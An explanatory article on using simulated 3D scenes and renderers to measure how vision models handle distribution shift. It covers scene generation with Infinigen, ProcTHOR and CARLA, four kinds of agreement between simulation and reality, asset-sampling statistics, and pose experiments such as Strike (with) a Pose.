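# Simulated test environments for measuring how vision models cope with distribution shift

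## What a simulated robustness test is

A simulated robustness test uses computer-generated scenes to measure how well a computer-vision model handles images unlike the ones it was trained on. The model might be a classifier that names the object in a picture, a detector that draws boxes around cars and pedestrians, or a control network that turns a robot's camera images into movements. Developers train such models on large collections of images. The models usually do well on other images from the same collection but often do much worse on images from elsewhere. Researchers call the difference between a model's training images and the images it later processes *distribution shift*, and they call images from outside the training distribution *out-of-distribution*.

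Suppose someone trains a phone app to recognise coffee mugs from shop photographs that show each mug from the side, in even light, on a white background. A user then photographs a mug from above in a dim kitchen, with a kettle hiding half of it. A person would still recognise the mug at once, but the app may label it a bowl. The dim light, the height of the camera and the kettle are *nuisance factors*, which are properties of the scene or camera that change the image but should not change the correct answer, or should change it in a known way. For example, when the camera moves, a detector has to draw its box in a different place, but that place can be worked out from geometry. For robots that learn from human demonstrations, *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a nuisance condition has to leave the state of the task, the criterion for success and the demonstrated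 movement all valid. A new tablecloth would meet this definition, but a vase in the path of the arm would not, because the demonstrated movement would now be wrong.

The kitchen example also shows why failures are hard to diagnose. Light, viewpoint and clutter all changed together, so any of them, or the combination, could have caused the wrong answer. Finding the cause would require photographing the same mug many times, changing one thing each time. A simulator can produce such a set of images with little effort.

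### Changing one thing at a time

A simulator stores a scene as a list of numbers, the *scene parameters*, usually written θ. They specify the objects and their positions, the materials, the lights, the weather and the camera. A person can set them by hand, or randomised rules can (procedural generation). A program called a *renderer*, R, then computes the image:

x = R(θ)

The model f receives x, and the tester scores its output f(x) against the correct answer. The correct answer also follows from θ, since the simulator put the mug there. To test one nuisance factor, the tester changes one component of θ, renders again and compares the two scores. The drop in score is S(θ) − S(θ′), where S(θ) is the score on the original scene and S(θ′) is the score after the change. Nothing else in the scene differs, so the change must have caused the drop.

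In *UnrealCV*, Qiu and Yuille (2016) ran a small test of this kind on a detector trained on ordinary photographs. They pointed a virtual camera at one sofa in one virtual living room and changed only the camera's position. Average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, although people could easily spot the sofa from every position. From one side, raising the camera from 30 to 60 degrees above the horizontal cut the score from 1.000 to 0.100. From another side, the same move cut it only from 0.710 to 0.649. The effect of a change therefore depends on the rest of the scene, so a serious test has to average over many starting scenes. The experiment ties the failure to the camera's position but doesn't explain it. Qiu and Yuille could only suggest that the detector's training photographs favoured certain views.

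Ten years later, *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea at a much larger scale. It collected 2,618 3D objects from 560 categories of ImageNet, the photograph collection that most image classifiers train on, and let the tester control nine numbers: four for the camera, three for the light and two for the background colour. Two of the 20 classifiers tested, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, had matching overall accuracy but differed markedly in how much they depended on background saturation and light strength, which an overall score would have hidden. The method can only find weaknesses in factors that θ includes, and this version of MAPS has no controls for texture, neighbouring objects or things that block the view. Galella and colleagues also say that they built it to compare sensitivities, not to measure absolute robustness in deployment.

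### Other ways to obtain shifted images

The most direct alternative is to photograph the shift. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues did this in 2019 for *ObjectNet*, a set of photographs with random backgrounds, object rotations and viewpoints. Object detectors of the time performed 40–45% worse on it than on other benchmarks. ACDC, a set of street photographs by Sakaridis and colleagues, covers night, rain, snow and fog. Such images don't look artificial, but the photographer controls little beyond which conditions to include. Galella and colleagues point out that ObjectNet has only a few settings per factor and no way to vary one factor while holding the others fixed. A foggy street also differs from a clear one in its traffic and parked cars, and the photographer can't choose how dense the fog is.

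An easier method is to alter the pixels of existing photographs. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at increasing levels of severity. The objects and layout stay the same, so a change in a model's accuracy can be attributed to the corruption. But because the photographs are two-dimensional, a filter cannot turn a mug around or move a lamp so that the shadows fall on the other side.

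In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether such filters can stand in for real weather. They ran a range of segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene, on artificially corrupted photographs and on ACDC. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other. The correlation between average scores was 0.759, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation. It was 0.867 for snow alone, 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 for artificial brightness changes against real night scenes. Agnihotri and colleagues call the corruptions a reliable proxy, which seems fair for the average, but they are little help for predicting how models will do in fog or at night.

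A third option is to generate the images with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by text or a sketch of the layout. It can produce things nobody has built in 3D, but it gives less control over the content. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, used DALL-E 3 to recreate street photographs from written descriptions. They could not precisely control how many cars appeared or where, and had to label the new pictures by hand.

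Control has improved since, partly because newer generators edit an existing image instead of starting from text. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), an image editor changes one thing in a robot's camera view, for example by replacing the backdrop or adding an object to the table, and a video model continues from the edited frame. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports that painting an unusual object into the first frame of a generated driving video still tends to produce artefacts, because the map that steers the generator contains no object at that spot. Randomly deleting objects from the map during training reduced the problem. A renderer avoids it because the image and the correct answer both come from the same θ. With a learned generator, somebody still has to check that an edit to the backdrop changed nothing else.

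### From virtual train stations to game engines

Vision researchers were working in virtual worlds before they simulated surveillance cameras. *Virtual Vision for Camera Networks Research* (Qureshi and Terzopoulos, 2014) describes two forerunners: "animat vision", which replaced laboratory robots with artificial animals in a virtual world, and an autonomous-driving project that used synthetic video from a simulated car in a virtual town. Surveillance was a natural next use, largely because real camera networks were so hard to experiment on. *OVVV* (Taylor, Chosak and Brewer, 2007) turned a commercial game engine into a surveillance test bed with several virtual cameras, automatically generated correct answers for every frame, and adjustable pixel noise and lens distortion. The same year, *Surveillance in Virtual Reality* (Qureshi and Terzopoulos, 2007) presented cameras that cooperated to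 follow pedestrians through a virtual reconstruction of New York's demolished Penn Station, which had room for over a thousand self-directed pedestrians. Qureshi and Terzopoulos used a virtual world so that they could repeat tests exactly. To compare two ways of steering a real camera, they would have needed the crowd to act out the same scene twice. Later simulators took their realism from the games industry. Virtual KITTI (2016) copied real driving videos into five virtual worlds and rendered seven variations of each. Other researchers collected images from the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. These looked superb, but Müller, Casser and colleagues complained in *A Photo-Realistic Simulator for Computer Vision Applications* (2018) that researchers could not rearrange the game's world or restart a test from the same spot. Access to the game engine solved that. UnrealCV let outside programs move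 the camera, lights and objects of any world built on Unreal Engine 4. CARLA (2017) offered an open simulator of city driving. Müller and colleagues' own Sim4CV added physics for cars and drones and assembled its streets automatically from building blocks.

In their 2014 chapter, Qureshi and Terzopoulos report an early objection that virtual video lacks the subtleties of real video, so results obtained with it may be inaccurate. The objection needs further argument to show that this difference in appearance could affect the accuracy of test results.

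### Looking real and having the same effect

A robustness test depends on whether a change in simulation affects a model as the same change does in reality, which is a separate question from whether the simulated images look real. Common measures of image quality assess visual likeness. SSIM compares two pictures by brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS compares the responses of a standard neural network to them. *Instance Performance Difference* (2024) notes that neither measure establishes how a given detector would perform. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) instead compares how a perception algorithm performs on the same content in real and simulated images.

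Cheng and colleagues give the formal reason why a model may behave differently on a simulated image and a photograph that look alike. Suppose a model's output barely changes for any image within some distance ε of the simulated one. If the matching photograph lies within that distance, the model's outputs for the two must be nearly the same. Beyond ε there is no guarantee, however convincing the simulated image looks to a person, and ε can be tiny for a brittle model. In one of their examples, a street photograph contained six cars near enough to matter. The detector missed two of them in the photograph but found both in the synthetic version, where it missed a third car that it had found in the photograph. The study used only 90 photographs, but one such case is enough to show that a model can behave differently on images that look alike.

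An unrealistic appearance also doesn't show that a simulated effect is a poor stand-in for the real one. The artificial snow in Agnihotri and colleagues' study looks wrong to a human observer, but it tracked real snow more closely than the other simulated weather effects tracked their real counterparts.

Some invented numbers show how a simulator can get accuracy wrong and still get the effect of a change right. A detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in clear real photographs, 60 in fog and 80 in the dark. In the simulator it finds 70, 40 and 60, perhaps because the virtual pedestrians look a bit like mannequins. As a forecast of accuracy this is poor. But fog costs 30 points and darkness costs 10 in both worlds, because a constant error b drops out of the subtraction:

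(clear + b) − (fog + b) = clear − fog

The simulator's error cancels out only if it is the same in clear weather and in fog. If the simulated fog were too thin and the detector found 65 pedestrians in it, the measured drop would shrink from 30 points to 5, and the clear-weather scores would not reveal the problem. Even when the real and simulated drops are both 30 points, the relative increase in missed pedestrians differs. Misses quadruple in the real fog, from 10 to 40, but only double in the simulated fog, from 30 to 60.

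The gap between simulated and real accuracy can vary widely across categories. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) reports that one classifier recognised 100% of simulated baseballs and 66% of photographed ones, but only 17.5% of simulated bowls and 84% of photographed ones. The comparison used one 3D model per category and made no attempt to match the scenes, so the low score for simulated bowls may be due to that particular 3D bowl.

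### Four kinds of agreement

"The simulation agrees with reality" can mean at least four things:

- *Score agreement*: simulated and real tests give a model the same accuracy or success rate. A team that has to meet a fixed safety threshold needs this.
- *Ranking agreement*: simulated and real tests put several models in the same order. This is enough for choosing between them.
- *Sensitivity agreement*: the nuisance factors that hurt a model most in simulation also hurt it most in reality. It guides a decision about which conditions to fix first.
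- *Failure agreement*: a model that fails on a simulated scene also fails on the matching real scene, and likewise for successes. Checking it takes a *paired test*, in which each simulated scene has a real counterpart set up to match it, as in the studio photographs that Leclerc and colleagues took.

The example now has two invented detectors, A (the one from above) and B, each tested in three simulators. Each cell gives how many of 100 pedestrians the detector found in clear weather, fog and darkness.

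| Test | Detector A | Detector B | What agrees with the photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 90 / 60 / 80 | 80 / 50 / 70 | |
| Simulator 1 | 70 / 40 / 60 | 75 / 45 / 65 | Sensitivity |
| Simulator 2 | 70 / 65 / 45 | 60 / 55 / 35 | Ranking |
| Simulator 3 | 90 / 60 / 80 | 80 / 50 / 70 | Score, ranking and sensitivity |

Simulator 1 has a constant error for each detector, so it correctly measures how much each condition lowers a detector's score. But the error is larger for A, so A ranks second even though it is the better detector. Simulator 2 correctly ranks A first in every condition, but it shows darkness as the worst condition instead of fog. Simulator 3's scores look perfect, but B could miss half of the pedestrians in the foggy photographs and the other half in the foggy simulations. B would then score 50 in both, even though its results would differ for every pedestrian.

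Failure agreement is the most demanding of the four. If it held for every model and condition without exception, the other three would follow for those scenes. Actual paired tests involve few models and some mismatches, so their failure agreement implies very little about the other three. Suppose model A succeeds on 85 of 100 real scenes and model B on 80, and the simulated and real outcomes match on 90 scenes for each model. If A's ten mismatches are all simulated failures and B's are all simulated successes, A scores 75 in simulation and B scores 90. The simulated ranking is then wrong despite 90 per cent failure agreement.

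Sensitivity agreement depends on how much the tester varies each factor, since that affects which one hurts the model most. *It's Not Just More Demos* grades every nuisance factor from L0 to L3 but does not claim that the strongest lighting change is as hard as the strongest clutter. Comparing the effects of fog and darkness in simulation and in reality is meaningful only if the simulated fog is about as thick as the real fog and the simulated night is about as dark as the real night.

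All four measures can also miss cases where a model gives the same output on real and simulated images for different reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, imagine a driving model that steers left in a real image because of a pedestrian, and by the same angle in the simulated copy because of a road sign. That agreement might not hold in the next scene. They propose comparing the image regions that decide the output, which they estimate by searching for the smallest edit that would change it. They also distinguish two uses of simulation that need different checks. The first copies a real scene and aims to match the photograph closely. The second deliberately departs from any real scene, by adding a hazard or changing the weather, so there may be no photograph to match. Paired tests can check only the first use, though much of simulation's appeal lies in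 the second. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their own work does not test the assumption that confidence in the first use carries over to the second.

### Testing is not training

Developers also use simulated images to train models, often with the same software, and evidence about one use is easy to mistake for evidence about the other. Training images can look unrealistic, as long as the resulting model does better on real images. In *domain randomisation*, for instance, developers scramble textures, lighting and object positions during training so that the model learns to ignore them. In a test, the model is fixed, and its behaviour on the simulated images should match its behaviour on the real images they represent. A random texture that helps a model learn may therefore be useless for estimating how often that model will fail in a real street.

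The two uses can also interfere with each other. *LychSim* (2026), a tool built on Unreal Engine 5, generates scenes with odd viewpoints, heavy occlusion and dense clutter, both to expose a model's weaknesses and to supply images for further training. Training on those scenes is a sensible way to repair a model, but they are then no longer out-of-distribution for it. A better score on more scenes from the same generator may only mean that the model has adapted to the generator. To check whether the repair worked, developers need real images, or at least kinds of scenes that they kept out of the training.

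## How test scenes are generated and rendered

Specifying an ordinary dining room takes an enormous number of scene parameters, including the shape of every chair leg, the grain of the table and the position of each fork. Infinigen, a free scene generator from Princeton University, produces all of them with randomised code and uses no ready-made objects, so it illustrates the whole process from random numbers to labelled images. *Infinite Photorealistic Worlds using Procedural Generation* (Raistrick, Lipson and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for natural scenes such as forests and coasts, and *Infinigen Indoors* (Raistrick, Mei and colleagues, 2024) added houses and their contents.

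### From a seed to a furnished room

Generating a scene begins with a seed, a whole number that starts a sequence of pseudo-random numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so another laboratory with the same code can rebuild the same scene. Infinigen feeds these numbers to its *generators*, small programs that each make one kind of object, such as a fish or a sofa. A chair generator first draws values for interpretable parameters, such as leg length. It then adds fine random detail and outputs a mesh, which is a surface made of small flat polygons. A tester can override any of the named parameters, for example to lengthen a chair's legs while keeping the rest of the chair the same.

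The natural-scene version of Infinigen has 182 generators with about 1,070 parameters, though Raistrick and colleagues warn that the parameter count may be too high because some parameters overlap. The indoor version has 79 generators for objects and 30 for materials. Infinigen builds surface bumps into the mesh instead of painting their appearance onto a flat surface, as video games often do, so depth labels for rough bark match the bark's actual shape.

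Arranging the furniture takes a different method, because the rules depend on the room. A desk in a study usually stands against a wall, whereas a dining table stands clear of the walls with chairs around it. In Infinigen Indoors the user writes such rules as constraints, and a solver searches for an arrangement that satisfies them as well as possible. It proposes one random change at a time, such as adding a chair, turning a lamp or making the table longer, and accepts the change with probability

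p = min(1, exp((l(s) − l(s′)) / τ))

Here l is a penalty for broken rules, s is the current arrangement, s′ is the proposed one, and τ is a "temperature" that falls from 0.25 to 0.001 during the search. The solver always accepts an improvement. If a change raises the penalty by 0.1, the solver accepts it 67% of the time at the start and practically never at the end. Accepting worse arrangements early helps because the solver may need to go through one to reach a better one. To move a table across the room, for example, it may first have to pull the table away from its chairs.

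Because Infinigen's solver can alter furniture as well as move it, a tester who changes one rule and reruns it gets a different room. A controlled comparison therefore requires arranging the room once, freezing it and editing a copy. The number of objects also depends on how long the solver runs. In a trial on 20 random scenes, Raistrick and colleagues got an average of 29 objects per scene after about 38 minutes and 50 after about 100 minutes. *RoomCraft* (2025), which presents a competing method, reports that Infinigen often omits furniture the user asked for because the solver leaves conflicts over space unresolved. A competitor has reason to look for faults, but testers can easily check for this one by counting the objects in the finished room.

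### Path tracing and rasterisation

Infinigen renders its scenes with Cycles, the *path tracer* in the free 3D program Blender. For each pixel, a path tracer sends a ray from the camera into the scene. Each time the ray hits a surface, the program picks a random new direction based on the material, until the path reaches a light or the program stops tracing it. The pixel's colour is the average over many such paths. This one procedure produces soft shadows, reflections in a glass and the tint that a red wall gives to a white tablecloth.

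Path tracing is slow because it averages over many random light paths. Too few paths leave the image grainy, and halving the grain takes four times as many. Infinigen traces 10,000 paths per pixel, or about 21 billion for a 1920 × 1080 image. On a machine with two processors and one graphics card, Infinigen took 3.5 hours to generate a natural scene and render it as a pair of images, one for each eye.

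*Rasterisation*, the standard method in games, starts from the objects instead. The program projects each polygon onto the screen, finds the pixels it covers, keeps the nearest polygon at each pixel and colours it with a formula based on the material and the lights. Graphics cards do this extremely fast, but each polygon is coloured without regard to the rest of the scene, so shadows, reflections and light bouncing off walls need extra techniques. Announcing an upgrade of its driving simulator, CARLA (2024) explains that much of the light on a real object comes from other objects rather than straight from the sun or a lamp. Lumen, the lighting system in the game engine Unreal Engine 5, approximates this indirect light.

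The difference in speed is large. *PUG* (2023), a family of image sets that researchers at Meta made with Unreal Engine, took about one second per image, at a much lower resolution than Infinigen's. Raistrick and colleagues exported their finished rooms to Unreal Engine and ran them at 60 frames per second. Blender's material code doesn't work in other programs, so their export tool converts each material into fixed images of properties such as colour and roughness, a step known as *baking*. Afterwards a tester can still move a lamp, but can no longer adjust the rule that produced the wood grain.

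How much realism a test needs depends on what it varies. Approximating bounced light matters more in a test of lighting or shiny materials than in a test of whether a detector can recognize a half-hidden chair. Testers can check whether the approximation affects a model's scores by rendering a sample of scenes with and without it.

### Where the labels come from

The labels are computed from the same mesh as the image. The depth at a pixel is the distance to the first surface along that line of sight, the segmentation label identifies the object there, and the object's pose is already among the scene parameters. Blender can output depth as it renders, but Raistrick and colleagues found that this output is often wrong around translucent surfaces, fog and blur. At a blurred table edge, a pixel can mix the table with the wall behind it, giving a depth where there is no surface. They wrote separate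 code that reads the labels from the mesh, which also lets users leave things like water or clouds out of the labels.

A chair's rotation label means little if the chairs in a collection were saved facing different ways. *LychSim* therefore adds a category, a standard scale and a standard orientation to the objects it takes from Unreal Engine's marketplace. It also records depth for each object separately, including the parts that other objects hide. These records can be used to calculate how much of a bicycle is hidden behind a pedestrian, which someone labelling a photograph could only estimate.

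### Ready-made objects and game worlds

Most simulators use a fixed library of assets. *ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) generates houses from 1,633 household objects of 108 types. It draws a floor plan, adds doors and lights, and then places objects by rules. For example, a sofa can go in a living room but not a bathroom, a fridge stands along a wall, and a dining table comes with four chairs. Testers can adjust the layout, lights, colours and materials, and many objects can open, close or break. The objects' shapes are fixed, however, so a tester can swap one chair for another but can't lengthen a chair's legs.

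ProcTHOR is fast, generating 10,000 houses in an hour on a workstation with four graphics cards. But in a crowdsourced comparison, people preferred Infinigen Indoors scenes to those of several earlier systems, including ProcTHOR, for realism, layout and lack of errors. Raistrick and colleagues acknowledge that better objects and lighting may have influenced the realism ratings, so the study doesn't show which program arranges furniture better.

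CARLA relies even more on manual work. For the first version, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, had artists model 40 buildings, 16 vehicles and 50 pedestrians from scratch, and laid out two towns by hand. They also kept the meshes light so that the simulator would run quickly. The simulator randomizes the vehicles' colors and the pedestrians' clothing, and the user controls the weather, traffic and cameras. The street layout stays fixed unless someone builds a new map. MattRoweEAIF (2024), in *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*, announced a move to that engine, with Lumen for lighting and Nanite for detailed geometry. An upgrade like this replaces the renderer R, so a model's old CARLA scores are no longer a safe baseline for its new ones.

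*LychSim* combines the two approaches. Its developers start from complete indoor and outdoor scenes made by professional artists, arguing that procedural rules miss much of the detail and irregularity of hand-designed places. They then mark the floors, roads and pavements where new objects may go, and a program rearranges and repopulates the scene within those limits. The placement of objects and the camera remains adjustable, but the objects keep the shapes the artists gave them.

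### Copies of real places

A tester can also build a virtual copy of a room from photographs. A *neural radiance field* represents the room with a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour and a density. *Gaussian splatting* represents the room as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs. With either method, software adjusts the stored values until pictures rendered from the original camera positions match the photographs. It can then render the room from new positions nearby.

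The camera is therefore easy to move, but the lighting is hard to change. The photographs record surface color and lighting together, and the basic form of both methods stores them that way. If a table cast a shadow when the photographs were taken, the reconstructed floor is darker there, and the shadow remains even if someone deletes the table or adds a virtual lamp. More elaborate methods try to separate color from lighting, but this involves guesswork, since a stain and a shadow can look the same in a photograph. By contrast, Raistrick and colleagues made 2,000 pairs of images with and without shadows by changing a setting on the lights.

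*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) avoids part of the problem by rebuilding the objects separately from the background. The system starts from a video of a real scene, such as a table that a robot works at, picks a representative frame and estimates the depth of each pixel. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, lists the objects. The system cuts them out one at a time and fills in the hole that each leaves. Another model turns each cut-out into a full 3D mesh, with made-up surfaces for the sides that the frame doesn't show. The vision-language model then guesses each object's mass and friction, and a physics simulator pushes apart any objects that overlap. The background can be a Gaussian splat or an ordinary scanned mesh.

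In the resulting scene, the objects can move but the background keeps its original lighting. Across 12 scenes, the automatic reconstructions had F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.92 (1 is perfect), and three minutes of manual tuning per object raised the range to 0.93 to 0.99. More relevant to testing, simulated success rates closely tracked real ones for several robot policies. SimFoundry can also generate variants of a scene, called "digital cousins". But a mug's cousin may differ from the original in shape, handle and texture all at once, which makes it unclear which difference caused a failure.

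### Scenes by language models and video models

Infinigen can only make objects that somebody has written a generator for. *InfiniDream* (Huang, Chien and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model Claude Opus 4.8 to write new generators. Given a description, the system finds the closest existing generator and lets the model edit a limited part of that generator's code, with the low-level algorithms normally locked. The model compares renders of the new object with the description and revises the code. Because the result is still a program, the tester can change its parameters or generate a new variation with another seed. The language model also chooses a general type of placement, such as rooted in the ground or afloat on water. Ordinary geometric code then finds an exact spot and checks for collisions, support and visibility.

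The evaluations of InfiniDream cover how its scenes look and do not test any vision model on them. The system had the best average scores on four automatic measures of how well images fit the prompt or resemble a reference picture, across 100 tasks with objects and 20 with whole scenes. Thirty people also compared its results with those of other systems. The reference pictures came from image generators, so resembling them is weak evidence of resembling photographs. InfiniDream also revises each object until it passes a vision-language model's check against the description, so its objects could be unusually easy for similar models to recognise.

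*LychSim* keeps the assets unchanged and has a language model arrange them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 furnished empty rooms from written instructions, checked the results from several viewpoints and corrected mistakes such as a vase hanging in mid-air. Other mistakes remained, including colliding objects and implausible layouts, which the developers attribute mainly to the models' weak spatial reasoning.

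A *video world model* is a neural network that predicts the next frames of a video from the earlier frames and the actions of a robot or car, without using a mesh. The tester controls the first frame, the actions and perhaps a text prompt or a map, as in the Veo and OmniDreams simulators described earlier. The model has no separate number for the lamp's brightness or the distance to the wall, so the tester can't set the brightness or read off the distance. Depth and segmentation labels have to come from another source.

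One compromise is to keep the 3D scene and let a generative model repaint it. According to *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025), CARLA can now pass its output to Cosmos Transfer1, an NVIDIA model that changes the weather, lighting, vehicles or architecture in response to a text prompt. CARLA's labels remain correct only where the repainting leaves the objects in place, and a prompt for different buildings seems likely to make some of them wrong. *PUG* objected in 2023 that generative models often ignore part of the prompt. Newer models follow prompts better, but testers should still have people or an independent segmentation model compare the repainted frames with the original labels.

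### Checks before anything is varied

Developers often cite training results as evidence that their scenes are good. Raistrick and colleagues trained a network to estimate depth from pairs of images, using 30,000 pairs from Infinigen. Of eight training sets, the Infinigen set gave the lowest error on a real photograph of a plant, but only the fourth-lowest average error over ten scenes, most of them indoors. These training results leave open whether a model that fails on a rendered plant would also fail on a real one.

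A very common one is having few assets per category. A thousand renders of four mugs are not a thousand independent tests of mug recognition. With A assets and R renders of each, the uncertainty (standard error) of the average accuracy is roughly

√(σₐ² / A + σᵣ² / (A × R))

where σₐ is how much accuracy varies between assets and σᵣ is how much results vary between renders of the same asset. More renders shrink only the second term. Suppose accuracy varies between mugs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With four mugs, the uncertainty can't fall below 10 points however many images the tester renders, while with 100 mugs the floor is 2 points. 3DB's score of 17.5% for bowls, for example, rested on a single bowl.

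Reusing one asset across many scenes helps a tester isolate the cause of an error. *PUG* renders 70 animal assets against 64 backgrounds in every combination of size, texture and camera angle, for a total of 215,040 images. If a vision model recognises the elephant on a road but not in a museum, the background caused the error, but this result covers only that elephant asset. Procedural generators can produce unlimited objects, but this only partly solves the problem because every chair from one generator shares the same code and may share the same oddity. To catch this, a tester can report results for each asset separately, calculate error bars by resampling whole assets instead of images, and repeat the test with objects from another source.

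Unnatural layouts are harder to measure. Software can find objects that float or pass through one another, but it can't easily detect when a room feels wrong, so people need to look at scenes drawn at random rather than the developers' favourites. Both Infinigen papers print such random samples. Odd arrangements are fine when they are the subject of the test, but the unaltered scenes should be ordinary. If a kitchen contains a bathtub, for example, the model may already be failing because of the bathtub before the lighting is changed.

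Labels can be geometrically exact and still ambiguous. The depth of a window could be the distance to the glass or to the tree behind it. A plain round vase has no front, so its rotation has no single correct value. A label may also name an object with only a few visible pixels. The original CARLA puts all vehicles in one class, so its labels can't be used to test whether a model can tell cars from buses. Test designers can address these problems by fixing the labeling conventions in advance and then showing people the same images the model gets, at the same size and with the same answer choices. If people can't agree on the answer for an image, the model's error on it is weak evidence of a flaw in the model.

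Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, defend their use of Infinigen scenes on similar grounds, saying that people can still easily perceive the depth in them. People must be able to recognise what a scene shows, but that isn't enough, because a model may fail because of some trait of rendered images that people ignore. The tester should therefore compare the model's accuracy on the unaltered renders with its accuracy on photographs of the same kinds of object. A low starting score also limits what the test can measure. A classifier that recognises 17.5% of the bowls can't lose more than 17.5 points, however badly fog would affect it in reality. Testers should use the same scenes for every model, preferably scenes chosen by people, because discarding those a model fails at the start would give each model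 a different set, biased in its favour.

A model can also do suspiciously well because it trained on similar synthetic images. Nugent and colleagues chose Infinigen partly because none of their nine models had trained on it. Testers have to check this again for every new model, since Infinigen is free and its makers promote it as a source of training data. ProcTHOR splits its assets into separate groups for training and testing, and Deitke and colleagues also provide ten artist-designed houses for testing only. Such splits help only if the model's developers respected them. Even test sets from different teams may overlap, because *PUG* and *LychSim* both take objects from the marketplaces of Epic Games, the maker of Unreal Engine. If a developer doesn't disclose the training data, the tester can compare models on photographs and on scenes from an unrelated simulator. A model that leads only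 on Infinigen scenes has probably trained on similar ones.

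## Varying pose, layout, lighting and materials

Once the unaltered scenes have passed these checks, the tester can start changing them. Some changes are much easier to simulate faithfully than others. Turning a school bus by 30 degrees takes simple arithmetic, and the result is as accurate as the 3D model of the bus. Replacing its yellow paint with chrome is harder, because chrome reflects the whole street, so the simulator must also model the street accurately. The change also makes the label uncertain, since a bus that isn't yellow may not be a school bus.

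### Rotation, translation and projection

To change an object's pose, a simulator takes each corner point p of its mesh, multiplies it by a rotation matrix R and adds a translation T:

p′ = R p + T

R combines yaw (turning on the spot), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and roll (tipping sideways). These three angles and the three components of T fix a pose, provided everyone applies the rotations in the same order. A bus that rolls onto its side and then pitches by 90 degrees ends up facing a different way from one that pitches first.

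The simplest camera model is the pinhole, in which all light passes through a single point. If a corner of the mesh lies at (X, Y, Z), measured from the camera with Z straight ahead, it appears in the image at

u = f X / Z + c_u,  v = f Y / Z + c_v

where f is the focal length in pixels and (c_u, c_v) is the centre of the image. An object of height h at distance Z is therefore about f h / Z pixels tall.

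Suppose a mug 10 cm tall stands 1 m from the camera, and a kettle 20 cm tall stands 2 m away. With f = 1,000, each is 100 pixels tall. The tester can double the mug's height in the image in three ways:

| Change | Mug | Kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Double the focal length | 200 pixels | 200 pixels |
| Move the camera 0.5 m closer | 200 pixels | 133 pixels |
| Double the size of the mug itself | 200 pixels | 100 pixels |

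A longer focal length enlarges everything equally and crops the edges of the picture, but it can't reveal the part of a kettle hidden behind a mug. Moving the camera can bring hidden surfaces into view, and it changes the relative sizes of near and far objects.

Published tests change an object's apparent size in different ways. *BEHAVIOR Vision Suite* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a toolkit for indoor scenes, varies "zoom" by changing the focal length with the camera fixed, although one caption in the paper describes this as object proximity. *PUG* resizes the object. A detector could cope well with one of these changes and badly with another, so calling it "robust to size" means little without saying how size was varied.

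*DORI*, a standard for surveillance cameras, avoids part of the problem by measuring pixels per metre of the subject, which for a pinhole camera is f / Z. It requires 25 pixels per metre to detect a person and 250 to identify a stranger. *SynDORBench* (2026) uses this standard to set its viewing distances. It tests whether vision-language models can tell if a synthetic scene contains a person and what the person is doing, while varying the light, the camera angle and the person's pose.

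Turning an object also differs from moving the camera around it. Both can show the same side of a mug, but turning the mug changes which part of it the lamp lights, while moving the camera changes the background.

All of this is exact for an ideal pinhole camera, so most errors in a rendered pose come from the asset. For example, the artist may not have modelled the underside of the bus because game players never see it.

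### Familiar objects in strange poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known experiment on pose in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, all vehicles or street objects from ImageNet categories. Google's Inception-v3 classifier was right 83.23% of the time on 36 ordinary views of each object, compared with 77.45% on ImageNet photographs. This suggests that rendering alone did not confuse the classifier, though the objects were chosen partly because the classifier did well on these views.

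Alcorn and colleagues then placed each object at random angles and positions against a plain background. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of poses. This figure doesn't estimate how often the classifier would fail on a street, because the sampling made a fire engine as likely to be upside down or far away as upright and near. Alcorn and colleagues call classifying an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

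A second test is more informative about stability. For each object, the researchers took 100 random poses that the classifier had got right and changed one of the six pose parameters at a time, trying 100 new values for each. The median failure rate was 42% for sideways movement, 69% for yaw, 81% for distance and 83% for pitch. A change in pitch of about 8 degrees or a sideways shift of 2 pixels could be enough to cause an error. However, the starting poses were not ordinary views, and the classifier may have barely recognised the object in many of them.

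The poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled two other ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, in 99.9% and 99.4% of cases. They fooled YOLOv3, a detector trained on different photographs, in 75.5% of cases. The AlexNet figure is weak evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet also got 99.67% of random poses wrong in a separate experiment in the same paper.

Retraining AlexNet on random poses of the 30 objects cut its error on those objects to 6.7%, but its error on seven objects it had not trained on was still 89.2%. The network had learned how the 30 objects look from all sides, and little of this carried over to other objects. Testing a retrained model only on the objects used for retraining would not reveal this failure to generalize.

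### Failures without any distribution shift

Alcorn and colleagues left two explanations open. ImageNet may lack photographs of buses from below, or classifiers may be unstable even near poses they were trained on. To distinguish between these explanations, one needs to know exactly what the training images contained.

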